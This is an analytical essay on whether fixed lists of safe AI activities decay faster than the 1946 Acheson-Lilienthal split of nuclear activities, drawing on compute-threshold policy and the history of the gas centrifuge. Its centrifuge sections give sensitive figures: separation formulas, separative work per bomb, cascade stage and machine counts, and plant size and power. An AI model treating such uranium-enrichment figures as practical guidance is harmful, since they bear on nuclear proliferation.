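# Would a fixed list of safe AI activities go out of date faster than its nuclear counterpart?

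## The 1946 line between safe and dangerous atomic activities

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), commonly called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, is an American plan in which Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues divided atomic work into two classes. Nations and private firms would carry out "safe" activities under licence, while an international body would own and run the "dangerous" ones. Barnard and colleagues also warned that the line between the two would move as knowledge grew. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, Emery-Xu and colleagues explicitly revived the plan's idea of international control for AI in 2024. A similar line for AI would have the same problem as the 1946 one, because the technology would keep changing after the line was drawn. Whether it would go out of date faster than an atomic line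 depends first on what each line consists of.

### What a bomb needs, and what an AI model needs

A nuclear bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of very heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus, it releases energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain such a reaction, so every route to a bomb starts with uranium ore. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is U-238, an isotope (a form of an element with its own atomic weight) that does not work as a bomb's explosive. A bomb-maker needs either U-235, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, or plutonium, an element that forms when U-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. Enrichment separates U-235 from U-238, although the two behave almost identically in chemical reactions. In 1946 the United States enriched uranium in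 enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made plutonium in reactors at Hanford, Washington, and built weapons around these materials at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. Thorium, a metal slightly more abundant than uranium, cannot sustain a chain reaction alone, but a reactor containing a fair amount of uranium can turn it into bomb material.

A modern AI model is a file of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which determine the model's output for a given input. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run huge amounts of text or other data through the model and adjust the weights a little after each batch. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight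 for each token of data, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People who want a line for AI usually define it as a threshold of training compute.

AI and nuclear technology do not match stage by stage. Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is intangible software, while uranium is a metal that inspectors can weigh. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal based on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepts this about the trained model but not about training, which needs very expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. That seems right, but unlike plutonium, a trained model's weights can be copied for almost nothing by anyone who holds them.

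### Why the consultants wanted a line

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare for talks in the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The committee gave the work to a board of five consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three executives, from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) identifies Oppenheimer as the primary author of the board's report. The board finished in under eight weeks and offered the report as "a place to begin".

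The consultants started from the obvious plan, which was to outlaw the bomb and enforce the ban by inspection. They gave it up because atomic work for power and atomic work for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to judge what its operators meant to do with the product. They cited an estimate that one type of enrichment plant, if run by a nation, would need 300 inspectors to offer even a real hope of catching diversion. They also thought that a body that only inspected would fall behind the technology, and so would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle it had never heard of.

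A complete international monopoly was the other extreme. In the chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that separates safe from dangerous activities, the consultants argue that such a monopoly would cause resentment, create its own suspicion and evasion, and eventually lose the support that security depended on.

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed separating dangerous atomic activities from safe ones. An Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations and with its own charter, would control the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, do all research on atomic explosives, and license the safe activities. The main attraction was that nobody would have to judge a country's motives. A national uranium mine would break the rules as soon as it opened, whatever the ore was for, and other governments could treat it as a warning.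 But the scheme would work only if everyone knew which activities were dangerous and the licensed ones really were harmless.

### The test and the lists

An activity counted as dangerous if it solved any one of three problems in making atomic weapons:

1. getting the raw materials;
2. producing U-235 or plutonium of suitable quality and in sufficient quantity;
3. using those materials to make weapons.

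An activity counted as dangerous if it solved even one of the problems of making a weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted, even though a mine is no use for war without processing plants and weapon works. The test also covered what an installation could do after "subtle alterations", so a reactor counted as dangerous if its operators could switch it to making bomb material with minor changes. The consultants exempted amounts of material and rates of production that were small compared with what a weapon needs.

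The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also covered the quality of the material. According to the report, denaturing, which means mixing fissionable material with other isotopes of the same element to make it hard to use in a bomb, would let reactors run on fuel that no known method could turn directly into an explosive. Under its working rule, an installation was safe if its material was both denatured and too little for a bomb, provided it did not itself make large amounts of suitable material. If only one of the first two conditions held, the installation might still count as safe with some supervision. An installation with large amounts of material that was not denatured counted as dangerous.

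Applied to the technology of 1946, this produced seven entries.

| Activity | Class | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers in science, medicine and technology | Safe | No safety reason to limit them |
| Small reactors on denatured fuel, for research and for making radioactive materials | Safe | Too little material, and of the wrong quality |
| Large power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe, with some supervision | Diversion would be slow, difficult and conspicuous |
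| Prospecting, mining and refining of uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Raw materials |
| Enrichment of U-235 "by any methods now known to us" | Dangerous | Fissionable material |
| Reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Dangerous | Fissionable material |
| Research and development in atomic explosives | Dangerous | Weapon-making |

The consultants called large power reactors, those of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, a "more marginal" case. To get bombs out of one, a government would have to shut it down, clean the fuel of radioactive fission products, separate out the denaturant and build weapon plants. They guessed that this might take two or three years and yield a small number of weapons. They also had a political reason for classing these reactors as safe, which was to open a large part of atomic power to nations and firms. The fuel would still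 have to come from dangerous plants, which would generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt produced in a safe reactor, so roughly half of all atomic power would stay with the Authority.

The scheme could class an activity as "safe" even if it left a physically possible route to the bomb. It classed power reactors as safe because that route was long and easy to see. This was a judgement about difficulty, and better technique can shorten the route even if the wording of the list stays the same.

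The entry on enrichment shows a different weakness of lists. Read literally, it covers only the methods known in 1946, so a regulator with only the list would have to amend it after each invention. The three-problem test would already cover a new process, because the process would still produce U-235. The test helps less with activities already marked safe. If somebody worked out how to make a bomb from denatured plutonium, the test would still be sound, but somebody would have to notice that the old verdict on reactors was now wrong.

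### What they expected to change

Barnard and colleagues expected some parts of the field to change more slowly than others. The special place of uranium rested on physics that many experiments had checked, and they saw no sign that new discoveries would overturn it. They rejected two popular views of the subject. In the first months after Hiroshima, many people thought that the bomb rested on a few simple secrets that would not change. Later, many came to think that the field was moving too fast for any account of it to remain valid, and one high official had supposedly predicted that scientists would soon extract atomic energy from clay. Barnard and colleagues wanted arrangements with a reasonable prospect of holding for "the next decade or two", and they judged that control of uranium and thorium met that standard. If other materials turned out to work, they thought, adding them to a running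 system would be far easier than setting up the first one.

They were much less confident about techniques. They expected researchers to find cheaper and simpler ways of producing fissionable material, and to learn much more about explosives within a few years. The Oak Ridge enrichment plants were huge and used enormous amounts of power. They wrote that this would quite probably always be true, but that it was "not a law of nature". They were right to be cautious, because the gas centrifuge later provided a much more compact way of enriching uranium.

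The plan therefore provides for revision throughout. The consultants listed six features that any adequate scheme must have, and one was the ability to cope with new dangers, which for them meant an organisation that could readily extend or contract its reach. Re-examining the line was one of the Authority's standing functions, since it might shift "from time to time in either direction". The strongest statement, at the end of the chapter on safe and dangerous activities, is that the line "will not stay fixed" and that no international agency can "deserve confidence" unless it is qualified to re-examine that line.

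The word "qualified" is important here. The consultants proposed that the Authority do the most advanced work in the field itself, including research on explosives, because only the best-informed organisation could tell where the line should run. They thought an agency that only policed the field would soon know too little to recognise a new danger. They did not propose a review date. On this view, a rule requiring a review every few years achieves little if the reviewers learn of a new technique later than the people using it.

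The Acheson-Lilienthal report is weaker on how the Authority could withdraw a safe activity from national hands if new discoveries showed it to be dangerous. The report lists this among several policy questions and treats them all as manageable, but it is probably harder than the report suggests. By that time a country would have built its reactors, trained its staff and come to rely on the electricity. The leasing system offers part of an answer, because the Authority would own all the fissionable fuel and could set new terms or stop supplying it. But a government that already had the fuel in its reactors could refuse to hand it over. Loosening a restriction raises no comparable difficulty, so the boundary will tend to err towards permitting too much.

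### Who would move the line

In its chapter on organisation, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes that the Authority's charter name, as far as practicable, the areas that were clearly dangerous and those that then seemed clearly safe. The consultants expected difficulty in the middle of the range, where the division is less sharp. They listed as a separate difficulty the need for a way to reclassify activities when new knowledge shifts the line.

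The consultants saw three possible levels for such decisions. Some would need the approval of the individual nations. Others might need only the consent of a United Nations organ such as the Security Council. The Authority could settle the rest by administrative action. The consultants left it to the negotiators to decide which changes belonged at which level.

The choice is largely between speed and consent. If every nation must approve a change, no government is bound by a line it never accepted, but any one of them can delay the change. The Security Council has fewer members, though in 1946 each of the five great powers could veto its decisions. The Authority could act fastest and on the best information. But it could also take an industry away from a country on its own staff's judgment, and it is a lot to ask governments to agree to that in advance.

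American policy leaned towards letting the Authority redraw the line. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, kept the principle of revision. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for constant re-examination of the dividing line and for the power to revise it as conditions and discoveries required. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) described a more detailed American memorandum in a cable of 2 July. Under it, the Authority would determine which further facilities and activities were dangerous, in a manner set out in its charter, and could add new fissionable materials to those it alone produced. Diplomats were warier about letting the agency decide where plants and stockpiles should go. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, describes how the UN commission's second report, in 1947, denied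 the agency any power to set policy on this because such decisions affected world security. Moving the line between safe and dangerous work would affect security at least as much, and governments might well have insisted on the same control.

The 1946 proposal was therefore never a static list, meaning a list of permitted and forbidden activities with no procedure for changing it. It is a mistake to cite the plan as a model of a fixed line, or to try to refute it by pointing out that technology changes. The consultants are vague about how fast the list must be revised, using the words "constant" and "continually" but giving no interval. The durations they do give are long by the standards of computing: a decade or two for the reliance on uranium and thorium, two or three years to turn a diverted power reactor into a few bombs, and a year or more between the seizure of a plant and enough weapons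 to affect a war. At that pace, an Authority that needed a year to reclassify an activity would probably have been quick enough.

Wu recounts that Baruch revised the plan to add punishments that no great power could veto, the Soviet Union rejected it, and the UN suspended the talks in November 1949, so the list was never tested as law.

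## What it means for a list of safe activities to decay

Because no government ever applied the 1946 list, nobody can look up the year in which it stopped working. One can only compare its entries with later technology, and the result depends heavily on what counts as failure. Decay means the growing mismatch between a fixed boundary and the danger that its authors wanted it to track. A list can go wrong in at least five ways, and not all of them are decay:

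1. Missed danger: a permitted activity becomes dangerous.
2. Needless control: a forbidden activity becomes harmless, or so commonplace that controlling it no longer makes anyone safer.
3. Lost enforcement: the list still classes an activity correctly, but so many actors can carry it out that nobody can enforce the rule.
4. Broken measure: the quantity named in the rule, such as training compute, stops rising and falling with the danger.
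5. Original error: the classification was wrong on the day its authors wrote it.

A list decays when it begins to miss dangerous activities, restrict safe ones, or rely on a measure that no longer works. It is a separate problem if the boundary is still in the right place but inspectors can no longer enforce it. A mistake in the original list was there from the start, so it isn't evidence of how fast a technology changes.

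A classification now known to be wrong has decayed if someone who knew all the facts of the day would have accepted it. Otherwise, it was an error from the start. This can be hard to establish. Denatured plutonium is the obvious candidate for an error on the 1946 list. In a clarification to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in April 1946, scientists conceded that secrecy about the technical facts had led the public to misunderstand how much safety denaturing offered.

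AI rules can contain the same kind of error. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. If a specialised biological model of that size could help design a pathogen, a single threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss it from the first day, however slowly AI progressed. A 2023 US executive order dealt with this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence data.

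A list's decay can be measured as the extra harm the list does compared with the one that well-informed people would write today. The measure is analogous to one used in research on financial crime. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) studies systems that score transactions for signs of illicit activity and flag those above a cut-off. It sets the cut-off from old data, holds it fixed, and compares the resulting losses with those under the best cut-off for the later period. The scoring model is the same in both cases, so the gap comes entirely from the stale cut-off.

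The best cut-off in that study also depends on how bad false alarms are compared with missed cases, so a boundary can go out of date even if the technology doesn't change. Heim and Koessler (2024) similarly argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the risk from an AI model depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with attacks, as well as on what the model can do. Better defences could therefore make a sensible control unnecessary even if the model stays the same.

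### Enrichment "by any methods now known to us"

The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that drives the heavier uranium molecules outwards, is probably the best-known technique that disrupted nuclear controls. But no activity had to move from the safe side of the 1946 list to the dangerous side because of it, since enrichment was already on the dangerous side and still belonged there.

The centrifuge undermined an assumption about enforcement. In its chapter on the Authority's functions, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that a secret programme running from mine to bomb would be so vast that it "should be impossible to hide". Scientists advising the UN Atomic Energy Commission agreed that secret plants for making bomb material would be large and complicated, but warned that a government might split them into smaller units that were harder to detect (United Nations, 1946). They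 also considered whether somebody might find a simpler and cheaper way to separate U-235.

The wording covered the centrifuge because the method was public knowledge by then. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, describes how the first attempts to separate isotopes by centrifuge failed, the physicist J. W. Beams later succeeded with a high-speed machine, and engineers developed tall centrifuges at the suggestion of the chemist Harold Urey. It lists the centrifuge among the methods that had worked, to varying degrees, for uranium.

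Enrichment by laser is a harder case. Nobody had built a laser in 1946, so on a literal reading it falls outside the entry. But "now known to us" seems more naturally read as describing the limits of the consultants' knowledge than as permitting every later invention. They introduced the dangerous entries as activities they would class that way "at the present time".

A static list without the three-problem test behind it would have a gap, and the effect would depend on the default. The list would miss new routes to the bomb if everything unlisted were legal, and would needlessly control harmless inventions if everything unlisted were illegal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) mostly choose the stricter default for their draft treaty: anyone training a model with more than 10²² FLOP could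 use only techniques on an approved list. They worry that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to invent methods outside the definition.

### A plant that shrinks tenfold every decade

Suppose a forbidden plant shrinks tenfold every decade and nobody changes the rule. A reasonable starting point is the gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium by passing it as a gas through porous barriers. By United Nations figures, it covered 60 acres, cost $545 million and employed 25,000 construction workers at the peak. After ten years, a plant with the same output would cover six acres. After thirty, it would be a workshop of about 240 square metres that 25 people could build, and after forty, it would fit in a large garage.

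A list of safe nuclear activities could plausibly go out of date as technology improves. According to Time's *Atoms at Retail*, a centrifuge's effectiveness rises with the fourth power of its rotor speed, so doubling the speed makes it sixteen times as effective.

If uranium could be enriched in a garage, the list's ban on enrichment would still be right, because the product would be as dangerous as enriched uranium from Oak Ridge. But the consultants also wanted "any visible operation by others" to be a danger signal. A garage would give no such signal, so the ban would be close to useless as a warning.

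The damage would also spread to the entry on large power reactors, which counted as safe partly because removing the denaturant from their fuel was so much work. With uranium fuel, that means enriching it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* predicted that this would take complex installations, smaller than those at Oak Ridge but still a large effort. If enrichment could be done in a garage, much of the case for calling those reactors safe would disappear, even though the reactors had not changed. The list would then have decayed, because the loss of enforcement on enrichment would have caused it to miss a danger from reactors.

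Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, separates classification from enforcement in much the same way for AI. A threshold on training compute works only if models below it stay harmless and dangerous models need large clusters of chips that governments can monitor. Distributed training, in which a developer spreads one training run over many small clusters, threatens only the second condition. The run uses as much compute as before and is still illegal, but inspectors may not see it. Algorithmic progress threatens both conditions, because a developer can then train a dangerous model with fewer chips and stay below the threshold.

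Diffusion, the spread of an ability to more states, firms or people, can also make a permitted activity dangerous. The UN scientists thought small research reactors unimportant as a source of bomb material "unless present in large numbers", while the American consultants saw no real danger in a dozen or more in one country. The total can matter even if no individual reactor changes. A list that classifies installations one at a time doesn't cover the total, so it would need a limit on the number per country.

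### When training compute stops tracking the danger

A compute threshold depends on a chain of correlations. According to Heim and Koessler, more training compute goes with lower loss (the error a model makes on its training task), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute a "very crude proxy" and would use it only to pick out models for closer study.

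Two developments weaken the link between training compute and capability. First, developers can cheaply improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, usually costs around 1 per cent as much as the original run. Second, developers have learned to make models more capable during inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. They let the model compute for longer on each problem, which adds nothing to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, finds that every existing threshold regime it covers counts training compute and that none attaches any duty to inference.

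A limit on training compute can go out of date because the number is wrong or because training compute no longer tracks danger well. If models trained with more compute are still more dangerous, but danger now begins at a different level of compute, a regulator can change the number. If two models with the same training compute differ greatly in danger because one runs for much longer, no single limit on training compute will work, and the regulator has to measure something else. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, which it describes as an imperfect approximation. This would probably track capability better, but users decide how long to run a model after its release, so a government would have to monitor use as well as training.

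Training compute so far looks like a flawed but still useful measure, since larger training runs still tend to produce more capable models. Whether a fixed threshold becomes too loose or too strict depends on which danger it is meant to address. Sastry and colleagues note that the compute needed for a particular level of ability falls over time, while the compute needed for the most advanced models rises. If the danger is a particular ability, such as helping to make a pathogen, the threshold becomes too loose, because models below it will eventually have that ability. If the danger lies in the newest models, whose abilities nobody has yet studied, the threshold becomes too strict, because it will come to cover many models that are no longer new. That would happen quickly, since training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance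 of AI Compute* (2026).

### Lists of kinds and numerical limits

Most entries on the 1946 list are kinds of activity, such as mining uranium or doing research on explosives. A list of this type tends to fail in steps. For example, the judgment that denatured fuel was safe would fail as soon as somebody found a way to use it in a bomb. A numerical limit can decay continuously, because each small improvement in method lets developers do slightly more with the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues accept that by the time their own ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP took effect, models trained at the limit would be more capable than models trained with that much compute today, perhaps much more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which also favours thresholds, predicts that better designs and training techniques would soon make any fixed threshold outdated.

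The contrast is only partial. The 1946 list also depends on quantities. "Small" reactors have to stay below some power level, and large ones counted as safe because turning their fuel into bombs would take two or three years. That delay could shrink month by month with no change in the list's wording. A numerical limit can also fail suddenly, if somebody invents a way of building AI that needs far less computing. In May 2024, Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. That September, OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which relied on long computation at the time of use.

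Not every numerical limit decays. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A 150-kiloton explosion releases as much energy today as it did then, because a kiloton measures the explosion itself. Training compute, by contrast, measures an input, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that it is further removed from risk than a model's capabilities, which are already an imperfect guide. The distance between the measured quantity and the harm probably predicts decay better than whether the limit is numerical.

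There are still good reasons to choose compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Scher and colleagues add that numerical caps prevent disputes over what a verbal rule means. A treaty that banned "dangerous" models would not go out of date, but its members might never agree on which models it covered.

How long a numerical limit lasts depends on its halving time and its margin. The halving time is how long it takes for the resources needed for a given result to fall by half, which would be about three years for the shrinking plant. The margin is the ratio of the level at which danger is thought to begin to the limit the rule sets. It halves with each halving time, and once it falls to one, people can do something dangerous while obeying the rule. Doubling the margin therefore makes the limit last only one halving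 time longer, and it bans more work that is harmless when the rule begins. For AI the margin is itself a guess, since, as Scher and colleagues say of their own limits, nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous model.

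## The gas centrifuge and how long it took to spread

The gas centrifuge shrank real enrichment plants roughly as much as the imagined tenfold reduction shrank Oak Ridge, and historians can date the change. The dates are easier to judge if you know roughly how the machine works and how much work it must do to enrich the uranium for one bomb.

### How a spinning rotor separates isotopes

An enrichment plant works with a gas, so its operators first combine uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, which turns to vapour at about 56 °C at normal pressure. Fluorine has only one stable isotope, so, as FAS's *How a Centrifuge Works* explains, any difference in weight between two molecules must come from the uranium. That difference is three units in about 350.

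Inside the centrifuge's spinning tube, called the rotor, the heavier molecules crowd a little more towards the wall, which leaves the lighter ones slightly more common near the centre. Wood, Glaser and Kemp, writing in Physics Today (2008), give the size of this effect as

α₀ = exp[(M₂ − M₁)v² / 2RT]

where M₁ and M₂ are the two molecular weights, v is the speed of the rotor wall, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature and 300 metres a second, the speed of the most advanced West German machine in 1960, α₀ comes to about 1.06. Engineers get more out of the same rotor by making the gas circulate along its length, so that the lighter isotope collects at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. A typical machine then reaches a separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5. (The separation factor is the ratio of U-235 to U-238 in the enriched stream, divided by the same ratio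 in the waste.) One stage of gaseous diffusion, the Oak Ridge method, manages 1.004 at most.

The fourth-power rule that Time reported is a theoretical maximum. Wood and colleagues say that output actually rises closer to the square of the speed, so doubling the speed gives about four times the output. The top speed depends on the rotor's material, which has to be strong for its weight. A longer rotor also increases output, but above a certain speed it starts to bend and vibrate. A "subcritical" centrifuge is short or slow enough to stay below that speed. A "supercritical" one passes through it, which gives more output but makes the machine much harder to build.

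### Cascades and the work in one bomb

A single centrifuge doesn't produce a useful amount of bomb material, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the flow. Natural uranium has about one atom of U-235 for every 140 of U-238, and weapons-grade uranium has about nine for every one, so the ratio has to rise about 1,250-fold. That would take about 39 stages if each stage multiplied the ratio by 1.2, and nearly 1,800 if each multiplied it by 1.004. Wood and colleagues give 30 to 40 stages for a first-generation centrifuge.

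A centrifuge also holds only a few grams of gas, so a cascade of them reaches steady operation quickly. An operator who has been making reactor fuel can feed the product back in and start turning it into bomb material within days. According to the Physics Today article, a plant that fuels just one commercial reactor could make enough bomb material for dozens of weapons a year.

The usual measure of a plant's capacity is the separative work unit (SWU). It measures how much separating the plant does, not how much energy it uses:

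ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and each x is the share of U-235 in that stream. V is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the material gets purer in either one, so ΔU is the total gain in purity, weighted by mass. If a bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent U-235, a common round figure, and the waste contains 0.3 per cent, the formula gives about 4,800 SWU, and the plant needs about 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium.

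In the early 1970s the American diffusion plants drew 6,000 megawatts at full capacity and produced 17.2 million SWU a year. That is about 3,050 kilowatt-hours per SWU, or nearly 15 million to enrich the uranium for one bomb. The Soviet Union finished replacing diffusion with centrifuges around 1990. According to *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin 2004), its enrichment industry then used a tenth as much electricity as before and had two to three times the capacity, so each SWU took 20 to 30 times less electricity. If Soviet diffusion plants had been roughly as efficient as American ones, the centrifuges used about 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours per SWU. At that rate, a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year would draw less than 100 kilowatts.

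Each of the early centrifuges did very little enrichment. One that the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe built in Virginia in the late 1950s produced about 0.43 separative work units (SWU) a year, so enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year would have taken about 11,000 of them. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* describes how the European company Urenco went from machines of 1 SWU or less to ones approaching 100 SWU by 2004. At 100 SWU, about fifty machines could enrich enough for a bomb a year.

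### Eighteen years to a reliable machine

Frederick Lindemann and Francis Aston suggested separating isotopes by centrifuge in 1919, and physicists in several countries then tried for more than a decade without success. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia succeeded in 1934 with chlorine isotopes. He put the rotor in a vacuum to insulate it from heat, which reduced the currents that had kept remixing the gas.

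The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, at first thought well of Beams's method. In 1941 centrifuges received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, according to Wellerstein's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012). But the machines could not run for long without breaking down, and the project gave up on them in 1944.

A group of German, Austrian and Soviet scientists under Max Steenbeck solved the problem in the Soviet Union, where Steenbeck and Zippe were prisoners. Bukharin dates the breakthrough to early 1952. The new rotor was short and subcritical and spun on the tip of a needle. Its loose bearings let it settle around its own centre of mass, and a magnetic field drove it as in an electric motor. Wellerstein's account follows a 2012 history by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, who found that most of these solutions dated from around 1900. On that reading,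 the centrifuge was feasible during the war, but Beams had not found the right design. The project had put all its centrifuge work in his laboratory, so no rival team was trying another.

The Soviet government approved a pilot plant of 2,435 centrifuges in October 1955 and a large plant in August 1960, which opened between 1962 and 1964. By then the design had reached the United States. Zippe was released in 1956, American intelligence officers found him, and he rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. Much of this work was unclassified. The US Atomic Energy Commission then had Union Carbide, its Oak Ridge contractor, try to reproduce and improve on the design. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) cites Kemp's finding that a team of no more than 15 people mastered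 the machine, made every part themselves and ran a cascade within 15 months.

### Secrecy, Urenco and the Khan network

In February 1960 Union Carbide told the Commission that a small secret centrifuge plant, with enough output for a few weapons, "would not be too difficult" to build. It would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or thousands for a diffusion plant. The company estimated that a highly industrial country such as Sweden could produce bomb-grade uranium in about five years, and an intermediate one such as Brazil in six and a half. A country with little industry, such as Egypt, would take eight years and need outside help. The study contradicted the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants, who fourteen years earlier had expected that a weapons programme would be impossible to hide.

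After the Second World War, the United States turned down British requests for help with an enrichment plant, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. In 1954 it stopped a German firm from selling three low-capacity centrifuges to Brazil. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes how the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands reached a "gentlemen's agreement" in 1960 and 1961 to classify further centrifuge work. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that anyone could keep such a secret but thought it "worth trying". British experts pointed out that the published research was already enough to build an inefficient centrifuge that could make bomb material.

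British, Dutch and German partners founded Urenco in 1971 to sell uranium enrichment. A few years later Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had access to its centrifuge designs in the Netherlands, copied them and took them home. India's 1974 nuclear test had given Pakistan a strong reason to want them. Pakistan was making highly enriched uranium by the mid-1980s, and Khan went on to sell parts and drawings abroad.

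Iran received its first centrifuge components from Khan in 1987 and kept the programme largely secret until an outside group exposed it in 2002. It had installed about 19,000 machines by 2014, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites. Libya also bought from Khan, then gave up its equipment under British and American pressure. Iraq turned Khan down because it feared a trap. With help from German engineers, it tested a modified Urenco design shortly before the war of January 1991. North Korea probably made its own centrifuges by 2009.

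A centrifuge plant is hard to detect because it uses little power and releases little gas. Wood and colleagues put its power use at about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a restaurant's, compared with 10,000 for gaseous diffusion. Most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so air tends to leak in and very little gas escapes. Inspectors can detect the escaped gas only within a few kilometres of the plant, so they have to know roughly where to look.

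### Kemp's twenty countries

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, makes the strongest case that the technical barrier has gone. He argues that nearly any state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any part that export controls could block. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he describes a study of 21 programmes, with interviews of technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He concludes that the technological barrier "slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s".

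Most of the 20 countries acquired centrifuges largely on their own. Accounts of the study differ by one on how many did, but the difference hardly matters to the argument. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, says 13 built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 acquired centrifuges with a minimum of technical and human resources.

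Centrifuge teams were often tiny. Australia's programme began with two engineers and had at most six researchers in its first three years. Brazil's had perhaps ten to twenty people early on. Kemp estimated that independent programmes took two years on average to complete a subcritical design.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces Kemp's comparison of the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge with a centrifuge plant that could make one bomb's worth of uranium a year. The Oak Ridge plant had 12,000 workers at its peak and 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build the centrifuge plant, which would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Kemp thought it might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

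The physical part of this comparison is plausible. Wood and colleagues thought that a secret plant with about 2,000 machines, their example, could fit into 500 square metres. At the same density, 5,000 early machines of 1 SWU each would fill 1,250 square metres, the size of a large cafeteria, and draw about 200 kilowatts, which an ordinary generator could supply. The $20 million cost looks more optimistic. José Goldemberg, a former Brazilian science secretary, put his country's spending on centrifuges at about $250 million by 2005. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Brazil was building a lasting industry with 100 to 150 staff. But $20 million would cover only the smallest plant that would do the job, built by a team that already knows how.

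Kemp also offers an unusual explanation for the spread, which is that the abilities of states have grown while the technologies needed for nuclear weapons "have remained static". This is true of the least capable centrifuge that is good enough for a bomb, although the best centrifuges improved a hundredfold. A machine shop that could hold the necessary tolerances was at the forefront of engineering in 1955 and commonplace thirty years later. So the ability to enrich uranium could spread even if nobody improved the centrifuge, because ordinary industry was becoming able to build one.

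### Tacit knowledge and borrowed designs

Other specialists doubt that it's so easy. Carlson (2022) writes that the difficulty of developing enrichment and reprocessing "remains a major obstacle" to the spread of nuclear weapons. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. Kemp partly disputes this for North Korea. In 2013, MIT News reported that he and Joshua Pollack had found signs that the country might have avoided export controls by making the key parts itself.

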